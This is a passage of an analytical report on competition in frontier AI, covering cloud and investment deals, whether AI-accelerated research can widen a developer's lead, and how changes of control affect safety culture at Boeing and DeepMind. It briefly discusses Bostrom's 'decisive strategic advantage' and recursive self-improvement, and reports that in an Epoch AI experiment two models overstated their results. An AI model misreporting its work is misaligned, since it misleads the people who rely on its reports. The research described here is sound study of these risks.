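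Azoulay and colleagues were unsure about data network effects, and later events give more reason for doubt. ChatGPT had a huge early audience, but users' feedback was not enough to keep OpenAI ahead, and the lead in model quality changed hands several times. Feedback may still help within one field, such as programming, where Anthropic has many customers. Benchmarks are the least scarce of the six, since outside groups such as Epoch AI publish comparisons that any newcomer can use to show its model is good.

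Compute is scarce, but it is less specialized than the repair shops Mazda needed for its rotary engine. A data center built for AI can serve OpenAI one year and Anthropic the next, and a developer can use several data centers at once. A supplier's power therefore comes mostly from the shortage and would shrink if capacity became plentiful.

### Gans's reply

Gans agrees that a developer can't rely on keeping others from copying its models, and he considers it inevitable that some company will win. But he doubts that anyone can yet tell which asset will matter most. He recalls that in the 1990s the telephone companies seemed certain to win the internet economy because they owned the lines into people's homes. Regulators tried to open those lines to competitors and largely succeeded, but by then nobody expected the telephone companies to win. The main winner was Google, which didn't exist when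 people were worrying about the telephone companies.

Gans argues that Google won by solving the internet's biggest problem, which was that people couldn't find what they needed among so much information. Yahoo and LookSmart worked on the same problem but didn't see that they should help people find a page and then let them leave. Doing so would have conflicted with how they made money, much as the replacement effect would predict. Gans says he doesn't know what AI's biggest problem is, but his candidates include made-up answers, safety and communication between AI systems. He thinks the current leaders probably won't solve it, because companies find it hard to criticize their own investments.

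The comparison has weaknesses. Regulators opened the telephone lines, so the case can't show what would have happened if the telephone companies had kept tight control of them. Google could also answer a search at very little cost, whereas a frontier AI developer needs a great deal of compute for every new model. And the biggest problem is easy to name once the winner is known. Someone might now argue that the biggest problem in AI was getting models to finish long programming tasks and that Anthropic solved it, but they would be choosing the problem to fit the winner.

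Even so, Gans has a good point about timing, and Azoulay and colleagues accept that he might be right. If he is, they still expect a few companies to dominate, but some of those companies could be new. This fits the rise of OpenAI and Anthropic better than their main forecast does. That forecast could still prove partly right if compute owners end up with most of the profit, so the terms of the developers' deals matter a great deal.

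### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft has worked with OpenAI since 2019. By June 30, 2026, it had paid $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had promised to invest, according to its annual report. Its stake was valued at about $135 billion in October 2025, but Microsoft accounts for OpenAI as a company it can influence but does not control.

The two companies have rewritten their agreement twice since fall 2025. The terms below come from statements by Microsoft (2025) and Microsoft (2026).

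| | From October 28, 2025 | From April 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's stake | About 27% | About 25% by June 30 |
| Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can sell | Access to models for customers' own software only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, with a few exceptions | Everything on any cloud, but normally first on Azure |
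| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until experts confirm AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
| Supply of computing | OpenAI buys another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft loses its right of first refusal | Azure remains OpenAI's main cloud |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that rivals or exceeds human intelligence. Under the October terms, a panel of experts would have had to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, and large sums could have depended on the panel's decision. The April agreement replaced this with fixed dates. Quartz (2026) reports that a source told CNBC the revenue share remains 20 percent.

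Microsoft's most important decision right was over where OpenAI could sell. Many businesses keep their data with Amazon or Google and didn't want to move it to Azure to use OpenAI's models. Index.vn reported that OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained in an April memo that the partnership limited the company's reach among businesses. Exclusivity ended on April 27, 2026, when the companies issued a joint statement, which OpenAI published as *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*. Only six months earlier, Microsoft had given up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

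Amazon had already become a second large supplier. In February 2026 it agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract for Amazon's cloud services. OpenAI also used some of its new freedom to grant Amazon a smaller exclusive right, making it the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute OpenAI's Frontier platform for businesses.

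### What Microsoft's $10 billion consisted of

In the quarter ending September 30, 2026, Microsoft booked $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI, about 11 percent of its total. Bishop (2026) notes in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that this was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licenses for PCs and its own Surface devices. OpenAI made a loss that quarter, so the $10 billion was not a share of its profits.

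The $10 billion combines OpenAI's revenue share with its payments for computing, and Microsoft doesn't publish the split. OpenAI's own revenue for the quarter was about $10 billion, so a 20 percent share would be about $2 billion. The other $8 billion or so must be mostly payment for computing, and Microsoft had to cover the cost of chips, buildings and electricity from it. In total, OpenAI's charges from Microsoft were about equal to everything it earned from customers.

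Gains on Microsoft's shares in OpenAI are a third kind of income, recorded separately from revenue. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI and $6.5 billion in net gains on the investment, compared with a net loss of $4.8 billion on the investment the year before. The gains came mainly from OpenAI's reorganization in October 2025, so they too are a poor measure of how profitable OpenAI's business is.

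A revenue share is the most valuable of these per dollar, because Microsoft spends almost nothing to receive it. A cap and a 2030 end date limit its value. Microsoft can sell computing for as long as OpenAI needs data centers, but it has to keep building them.

### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Amazon and Google, Anthropic's two largest cloud partners, also own large stakes in the company. Its filing projected that Amazon would hold 14.7 percent and Google 13.7 percent after the November 2026 share sale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The final figures may differ slightly because the filing assumed a price of $74 a share and the actual price was $83. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), so each stake would be worth more than $200 billion.

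Owners of these shares have the same claim on the company's profits as ordinary shareholders, but they generally can't vote on its directors or decisions. The founders, who hold voting shares, and a trust have that power. Amazon and Google have thus bought a claim on income with almost no decision rights, the reverse of what the University of Toronto kept when it licensed insulin.

Computing contracts tie the companies together more closely than the shares do. Of Anthropic's $475 billion in cloud commitments, at least $389.9 billion is with Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX. Anthropic must pay much of the cloud bill even if it doesn't use the capacity. The cloud commitments alone equal about seven years of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, and chip leases bring the total to as much as $750 billion.

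The terms of Anthropic's contract with SpaceX are easier to find because SpaceX had to describe the contract when it sold its own shares. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts the price at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity in two groups of data centers. Either company can cancel. Suppliers usually report larger deals only as part of a total, so outsiders can't see what Anthropic pays Google or Amazon for each unit of computing.

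| Supplier and developer | Sources of income | Known rights beyond payment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Computing, revenue share, about 25% of the stock | Use of OpenAI's models through 2032, and normally the first release on Azure |
| Amazon and OpenAI | Computing, investment of up to $50 billion | Sole outside cloud distributor of one business platform |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Computing, sales fees, 14.7% of the stock | Generally no vote |
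| Google and Anthropic | Computing, sales fees, 13.7% of the stock | Generally no vote |
| SpaceX and Anthropic | $1.25 billion a month for computing | Can cancel the contract |

None of the rights in the last column would let a supplier choose what a developer trains or stop it from releasing a model. EMI, by contrast, lost control of decisions about CT scanners as well as most of the income from them.

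### Companies that own both models and data centers

Google can supply all of this itself. It designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, runs its own data centers, develops the Gemini models and delivers them through products that people already use. No cloud provider can ration its capacity or charge it a profit margin. Google also earns money when Anthropic, a competitor, succeeds, because it sells Anthropic computing and owns part of the company. Parameter reports that Anthropic agreed to spend $200 billion on Google's cloud over five years.

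This position also forces Google to choose, when chips are scarce, between using them for Gemini and renting them to Anthropic. Renting brings in money immediately but may help a rival win Gemini's customers. In terms of the replacement effect, Gemini and the chip-rental business can each lose from the other's success.

SpaceX also owns both data centers and models, since its AI business develops Grok. Yet it rents large amounts of data center capacity to Anthropic, which competes with Grok. Owning data centers hasn't been enough to make SpaceX one of the three developers that dominate direct business spending on models, just as money alone didn't save Pfizer's scanner business.

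The contrast between the two companies suggests that a leading model requires compute but also much more. Google also has a strong research staff and billions of existing users. SpaceX has found a use for its data centers that doesn't depend on having the best model, and its contract worth $15 billion a year may be a better business than selling a product few companies buy.

### How a supplier can exert power without votes

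The simplest way for an owner of computing capacity to influence a developer is to decide who gets that capacity when it is scarce. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* reports that in October 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he was glad the company had turned down some business. He didn't want all its demand to be for one service, and he said Microsoft had to pay for its own research and models. A developer that gets less capacity than it asked for may have to delay a model or limit how much customers can use it. Shortages can also affect a product's design. Azoulay and colleagues cite congressional testimony in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed not to build systems that maximize use, partly because chips were scarce.

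Price is another source of power. Suppose a developer and a supplier can earn 100 together, after paying for chips and electricity, and divide it as the inventor and the distributor did in the earlier example. If neither has an alternative, each gets 50. If the supplier could earn 30 by using the chips for its own model, the developer's share falls to

(100 − 30) / 2 = 35.

If the developer could also earn 60 by going to another supplier, its share rises to

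60 + (100 − 60 − 30) / 2 = 65.

In this example, the supplier's own model costs the developer 15, and having a second supplier is worth 30 to the developer even if it never switches.

Suppliers have their own models. Anthropic's filing describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors all at once. Microsoft has been free to pursue AGI without OpenAI since October 2025. In its April 2026 earnings call, it told investors that it had begun selling its own MAI models to business customers. It was also using OpenAI's technology to reduce the cost of its own products. Microsoft's Maia chips were running both companies' models by July, according to its next earnings call. EMI had a similar problem with Toshiba.

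Anthropic also sells to many of its customers through cloud companies' online marketplaces, which accounted for about 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. The marketplaces bill the customers and pass the money on after deducting fees. A business that buys Claude through its Amazon account could probably switch to another model there without signing a new contract. Selling through the marketplaces helps Anthropic win customers quickly but gives it less of a hold on them.

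An investor can influence a developer without having a vote if the developer is counting on funding with conditions attached. Google pledged up to $40 billion to Anthropic, of which $30 billion reportedly depends on milestones, as some of Pfizer's payments to BioNTech did. If a milestone were a revenue target, for example, delaying a release for more testing could cost a developer funding as well as sales.

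### What limits that power

Having several suppliers helps a developer most. OpenAI buys from Microsoft and Amazon, while Anthropic uses Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and smaller companies such as Nscale and Lambda. If one supplier raises its price, the developer can place its next order with another. The threat to switch is weaker for capacity the developer has already promised to buy, because it would have to pay twice if it switched. Long contracts protect a developer from shortages but reduce its bargaining power.

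Money from public investors also makes a developer less dependent on its partners. Anthropic's share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That is more than Google's entire pledge, and it has no milestones set by a competitor. Loans are another way to reduce this dependence. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported plan, not yet confirmed as complete in June 2026, in which investors would lend about $36 billion to a company that would own the chips, buying them from Google and leasing them to Anthropic.

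The $81.3 billion from Anthropic's share sale, the largest in history, equals about a sixth of its cloud commitments. Microsoft's buildings, servers and other equipment grew in value by $108 billion in one year, to $313 billion in June 2026. Anthropic could buy many chips with the money it raised, but it couldn't quickly replace its suppliers.

The suppliers depend on the developers too. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) bases its estimate on Microsoft's filings. Microsoft builds data centers years ahead of demand, so losing OpenAI could leave it with expensive equipment and no customer large enough to use it all. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6 billion in unpaid bills at the end of June. EMI's situation was different because GE could sell scanners without EMI.

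Owning shares in a developer gives a supplier only a limited reason to keep its prices down. If Google charged Anthropic an extra $1 billion, it would bear 13.7 percent of the cost as a shareholder, or $137 million, and still be $863 million better off. The risk that Anthropic might buy less or grow more slowly is a stronger reason. Microsoft is further protected because it has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue* reports that Microsoft booked gains on both investments in the same quarter.

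This balance favors developers while their sales are growing. Anthropic's customers can mostly reduce their use or leave at short notice. By June 2026 they had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future services, while Anthropic's cloud commitments were about 44 times as large. If a better model drew those customers away, Anthropic would still owe much of what it had committed to spend. Its suppliers could then ask for exclusive rights or a say in its plans in return for easier terms. Cetus was in a similarly weak position when it sold PCR.

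## Whether a lead in AI can grow until rivals cannot catch up

A developer whose lead kept growing would have much less to fear from long cloud contracts. None of the first movers described so far could expect their lead to grow. EMI's scanner didn't help its engineers design the next scanner, and ordinary first-mover advantages tend to shrink as competitors learn. But an AI model can write code and run experiments for the people building its successor. If that makes research much faster, the developer with the best model may keep widening its lead, and the record of earlier pioneers would be a poor guide to frontier AI.

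The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources that would let its holder dominate the world completely. In his argument, whether a project gains this advantage depends largely on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, compared with the gap between competing projects. If the change takes a few weeks and the nearest rival is six months behind, the leader finishes before the rival begins. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

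Commercial control requires a much smaller lead than one rivals can never close. A company with the only model that can do a valuable job can set the price and choose its customers, even if rivals will have a similar model in a year.

### A three-month lead after one year

Suppose a leader is three months ahead of its follower. The leader's models help with its research, so it works at double speed for a year while the follower continues at normal speed. The leader makes 24 months of normal progress and the follower makes 12, so the gap grows to 3 + 24 − 12 = 15 months.

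This assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. In the past, AI developers have learned a lot from each other through published papers, job changes and copied answers. If half of the leader's 12 months of extra progress leaks, the follower gains 6 months and the gap is 9 months.

If the leader works at *s* times normal speed, the follower works at *f* times normal speed, and a share *k* of the leader's extra progress leaks, the gap after a year is

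3 + 12 × (*s* − *f*) × (1 − *k*).

| Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Share that leaks | Gap after a year (months of normal progress) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | None | 15 |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 90% | 4.2 |
| 1.4 | 1 | 50% | 5.4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 50% | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | Any | 3 |

Whether a lead grows depends on the follower's speed as much as the leader's. If the leader is three months ahead and both start working twice as fast, the gap stays at three months of normal progress, which the follower can now cover in six weeks. The follower can also use the leader's public models in its own research, so the leader's speed advantage has to come mostly from its unreleased models or from having more compute to run them.

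The gap in this example grows steadily but doesn't compound, because the speeds never change. For a lead to compound, progress has to make further progress faster. Suppose every developer goes through three stages of six months each, the first at normal speed, the second at double speed and the third at four times normal speed. A follower that starts three months late is behind by three months of normal progress in the first stage, six in the second and twelve in the third. But it still reaches every level three months after the leader. Acceleration alone therefore doesn't put a leader out of reach. The leader also has to use those three months to slow its rivals down, such as by buying up scarce chips.

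### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

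This estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. A score that combines many benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October.

METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so the estimate doesn't show that Anthropic was gaining on its rivals. In the model above, Anthropic's lead would grow only if its rivals had sped up less.

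According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, researchers must have become much more than twice as productive to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capabilities depend on training compute and methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments is fixed, doubling the output takes 4 times as much labor, and tripling it takes 9 times as much. Because the easiest ideas are found first, Cotra puts the current figure at around 10.

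Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure in informal polls, saying on average that AI made them about 12 times faster. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that they voted with emoji reactions and that METR considered the polls very loose evidence. People may also be thinking of the tasks that AI does best. Kwa, another METR researcher, argues that faster coding increases research output much less than it increases the amount of code. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher can do at most twice as much research.

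Cotra's larger worry is that the acceleration will cause further acceleration. Simply extrapolating it leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. But Cotra says the extrapolation could fail because, as ideas get harder to find, AI has to keep making researchers more productive just to maintain the new pace.

Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as the plausible cause. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reports that the company said none of its existing models had crossed the threshold, but also that it had failed to notice earlier accelerations in time. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed it.

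Companies have a reason to tell investors that their technology will soon improve dramatically. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the original filing to mean that using AI to build better AI is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if this approach fails. But investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing, and METR reached its estimate independently.

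### Evidence from OpenAI, Google and Epoch AI

OpenAI's models also began to improve faster in 2026, at least by one measure. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the loss of OpenAI's models since 2022 on a sample of the company's own code. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the average probability the models gave to the correct next piece of text rose from 37 to 47 percent (as a geometric mean).

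Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A year of improvement at the later rate would have taken about seven years at the earlier one.

OpenAI's overall progress has probably not become seven times faster. Loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) argues that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from these later stages, so the earlier decline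 in loss understates how fast the company was improving. The test sample was also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured loss created the sudden bend in the curve.

The loss figures also don't show what caused the improvement. Pachocki forecasts that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. But new training methods can speed up progress even if people do all the research. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures around when developers introduced reasoning models. Competitors adopted that method within months, so it did little to lengthen anyone's lead.

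In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The laboratory attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more compute and investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. The October report deserves more weight because it included measurements, though Google's position may have changed since.

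If METR and Google DeepMind were both right in October, faster research had not yet given Anthropic a growing lead in released models. Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 that month, although Anthropic's research had become about twice as fast and Google's had not. Google may have made up the difference with compute, and most of Anthropic's gains may also have been in models it had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is much clearer when Anthropic's internal models are included.

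*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) suggests that AI is still much better at helping researchers than at replacing them. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2 percent. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method. The experiment covered only one problem, but its result fits METR's finding that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

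### How much a leader can keep to itself

Anthropic evidently thinks its rivals could learn from its methods. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publication could help competitors move faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, gave the same reason when defending the redactions. In the model, the redactions are an attempt to reduce the share that leaks. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures would show competitors where the company stood, though a loss figure reveals much less than a training method.

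Secrets are hard to keep while people do the important research, because they can change employers. If AI eventually did most of that research, fewer people would need to know the methods, and a leader might keep more of its progress from rivals. Rivals could still copy a model's answers after its release, so the leader would have to choose between selling its best model and protecting it.

So far, leads in released models have been short. In Epoch AI's record of the highest-scoring models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on November 18, 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro took it back 23 days later. These dates precede most of the acceleration at OpenAI, so they are weak evidence about how long future leads will last.

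A leader could also decide to slow down. Anthropic told investors it does not intend to let Claude design frontier models without effective human oversight. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on limits to loss, and cross each one only after they get better at understanding and monitoring their models. A follower could catch up on loss while the leader waited at a limit. But Anthropic has warned that developers might use the time to get more out of reinforcement learning or find better training methods, so the leader could end the pause with a larger advantage than a comparison of loss would show.

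### When faster research makes chips scarcer

Making researchers more productive doesn't give them more computers on which to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If AI makes researchers 10 times as productive and compute stays the same, progress becomes about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55). Each additional chip then contributes about 3.5 times as much to research as before, because researchers have more ideas to test. If compute also grows tenfold, progress becomes 10 times as fast.

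A developer in this position should buy more compute, and Tadepalli argues that Anthropic probably did. On this reasoning, AI accounts for only about 44 percent of Anthropic's acceleration and additional research compute for about 36 percent, with the rest unexplained. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in compute for experiments. Tadepalli's split assumes that additional compute costs no more per unit. If the cost of another unit rose about 2.5 times with every doubling, Anthropic would have bought much less, and METR's figure of 80 percent could be right.

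Anthropic's account gives some support to the view that better methods confer an advantage, and some to the view that more compute does. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A developer with better methods may therefore not need to match a richer rival's largest training runs. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because finding better methods takes many experiments, and Anthropic already spends far more on computing for research than on serving customers.

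Inventors would gain most if their methods stayed secret and chips were easy to rent, because they could extend their lead and make suppliers compete for their business. If methods leaked within months while chips stayed scarce, every developer would have similar methods, and those with the most compute would benefit most from them. If AI did little to speed up research, leads would probably remain a few months long, and sales networks and existing customers would matter about as much as they did in earlier markets.

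When chips are scarce, a developer whose methods never leak may still have to share its gains with its suppliers. If an additional chip is 3.5 times as useful to the developer, a supplier can ask for some of the difference in the next contract. Long contracts protect the developer if they fix the price, so Anthropic's $475 billion in cloud commitments could be an advantage, but they don't help with capacity it has yet to buy. If AI also makes Google's researchers more productive, each chip becomes more useful for Gemini, and Google may keep new chips instead of renting them to Anthropic.

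## What happens to a safety culture when control changes

Whoever controls a technology's development also decides how much testing is enough. New owners or managers may be less willing than the inventors were to accept delays for safety. One view is that the owner shapes the safety culture by setting the budget and deciding whom to promote. Another is that the culture depends on the people who practice it, so it weakens when they leave and may reappear wherever they go. Competition and legal rules may instead determine how careful a company is, whoever owns it.

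### What each claim predicts

The three claims give different answers when only one thing changes at a time.

| Claim | New owner, same staff | Same owner, safety staff leave | Same owner and staff, stronger competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture follows the owner | Culture changes | Little change | Little change |
| Culture follows the people who carry it | Little change | Culture weakens | Little change |
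| Culture follows competition and rules | Little change | Little change | Culture weakens unless rules bind every competitor |

The argument for the third claim starts with the income a developer loses by waiting. In the earlier example, a model earned $1 billion a month for four months, until a free model matched it. If the developer spent another month testing before release and the free model still came out on the same date, the developer would earn $3 billion instead of $4 billion. If a law made every developer test for another month, the free model would also come out a month later, and the developer would still earn $4 billion.

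In practice, several things often change at once. A sale, for example, can drive away staff. Kim (2020) found in U.S. Census data that employees who joined a company when it bought their start-up left at higher rates than its regular hires. Kim's explanation is that most of them had no say in the sale. A buyer can therefore lose a safety culture it meant to keep, although companies that bought several start-ups got better at retaining people.

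### Young companies that changed their founders' plans

Some of the best statistical evidence comes from a Stanford study of young technology companies in Silicon Valley in the 1990s. Researchers asked founders how they had originally planned to attract, choose and manage employees. Some founders had wanted a family-like company and hired people who would fit in. Others had looked for stars and given them freedom, or for engineers with the skills for the job at hand. A few had relied on formal procedures or direct orders. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) traced how 100 of the companies went on to manage their staff and found that these early plans lasted.

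The researchers also asked each company's current chief executive about employment, and found that the plan had changed in about half of the companies. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) then tracked which of 154 companies failed. At any given time, companies that had changed the plan were about three times as likely to fail as those that had kept it. Hiring an outsider as chief executive did not appreciably change the risk.

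Changing the plan also drove employees away. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) found that staff turnover was higher when a company got a new chief executive, mainly because the plan often changed at the same time. Most of those who left seem to have been long-serving employees, though the paper infers this from how long the remaining staff had been there.

Among companies that went public, market value grew about 5 percent a month more slowly if the existing leaders had changed the plan, and 3 percent more slowly if an outsider had also taken over. Hannan and colleagues suggest that employees feel more betrayed when the leaders who made the original promises break them.

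These results favor the claim about people over a simple version of the claim about owners, because new leadership did little damage if the founders' plan survived. But the study measured employment practices, not safety, and only 28 of the companies failed. Owners may also have started the trouble, since Rigoglioso (2007) reports that some companies introduced stricter controls under pressure from investors, especially when money was short.

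### Boeing after it bought McDonnell Douglas

Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas is the best-known case in which people blame a change of control for a loss of safety. Boeing was the buyer, and its chief executive, Phil Condit, stayed in charge. But Harry Stonecipher, who had run McDonnell Douglas, became president and later chief executive. According to *Boeing 737 MAX* (Larcker and Tayan, 2024), Boeing had put engineering quality first, while McDonnell Douglas had prioritized financial performance. Stonecipher said, "When people say I changed the culture of Boeing, that was the intent." Boeing also moved its headquarters from Seattle to Chicago, away from the engineers who designed its airliners.

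In 2018 and 2019, two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. The plane's larger engines tended to push its nose up, so Boeing had added software that could force the nose down. The software used only one sensor at a time, despite the long-standing practice of giving critical systems a backup. In both crashes, the sensor gave false readings.

Critics were blaming the merger years before the crashes. Around 2000, Fortune's *Boeing vs Boeing* described complaints that the company cared more about profits than products. The Los Angeles Times' *Some Hail, Some Fear Return of Boeing Ex-Exec* reported that some observers were calling the merger a reverse takeover before Stonecipher returned as chief executive in 2003. In 2009, nine years before the first crash, Crosscut's *Coming to grips with a changed old friend* quoted the industry analyst Richard Aboulafia, who argued that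 McDonnell Douglas had in effect used Boeing's money to buy Boeing and that the new company had taken power away from its engineers.

Competition from Airbus is the main reason to doubt that the merger caused the crashes. Boeing sold about 7 of every 10 airliners in the early 1990s but won less than half of new orders by the end of the decade. In December 2010 Airbus announced a version of its A320 that used 15 percent less fuel. American Airlines, a longtime Boeing customer, then said it would buy hundreds of them unless Boeing could offer something comparable. A new design would have taken Boeing five to nine years, while modifying the 737 would have taken three to five. Boeing chose the modification in 2011, 14 years after the merger.

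Training rules added to the pressure, because a rule can weaken safety if companies benefit from staying just below its threshold. Airlines wanted to avoid expensive simulator training, which regulators would require if the plane differed too much from earlier 737s. Boeing agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by $1 million per plane if pilots needed such training. This gave Boeing a reason to make the changes look small, and Larcker and Tayan report that employees resisted adding information to the training manuals that would have helped pilots understand the plane.

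Investors may also have changed Boeing independently of McDonnell Douglas. McMillan's *The Transformation of Boeing from Technological Leadership to Financial Engineering and Decline* points to their demands for higher returns and to as much as $43 billion in share buybacks. Under Condit, one of Boeing's own managers, production became so disorganized that the company had to stop two assembly lines for a month, according to Seattle Weekly's *Bad News Boeing*. Cranky Flier's *If Boeing Had Taken a Different Path* argues that the decline began before the merger, but one of its main examples, the heavily outsourced 787, came afterward.

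The merger probably made Boeing's leaders more willing to choose a quick and cheap modification, and moving the headquarters made it harder for engineers to object. Airbus would have put pressure on Boeing in any case. The claim about owners doesn't fit this case well, because Boeing's owners were the buyers and the culture changed through the managers who came from the acquired company.

### DeepMind under Google

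Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014 for more than $500 million, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). DeepMind's founders were concerned about the dangers of advanced AI and reportedly made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Google agreed to set one up but did not disclose its members.

DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. They suggested giving the laboratory a nonprofit's legal structure because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build, The Verge Today reported. Google ended the talks in April 2021, arguing that such a structure made no sense after it had spent so much on DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told staff that an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review their work, according to Fudzilla.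 Such a board can advise Google but is unlikely to overrule it.

In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. Hassabis led the combined organization. DeepMind had been known mostly for scientific research, but it now had to deliver a product, Gemini, and catch up with OpenAI.

Google's promises about weapons changed too. In 2018, after employees protested a military contract, the company pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Nolan (2026) describes these events in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, an account of DeepMind's troubles based partly on interviews with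 current and former employees.

More than 580 Google employees signed a letter against the Pentagon deal. Alex Turner, a member of DeepMind's safety team, resigned over it after months of trying to change the policy from inside. In May, staff in London started campaigning for a union. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily but offered talks through a British conciliation service. So many employees still held the earlier values, but they had no power to stop the deal.

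In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the laboratory was losing its independence. Google disputes this and says DeepMind will keep separate leadership and the freedom to direct its own research.

Google has owned DeepMind since 2014 and for years gave it considerable freedom, as Roche did with Genentech after 1990. The largest changes came after ChatGPT threatened Google's business and after the Pentagon became an important AI customer. Competition gave Google a reason to control DeepMind more closely, which it could do because it owned the company. A sale can therefore put a safety culture at risk long before any change is visible.

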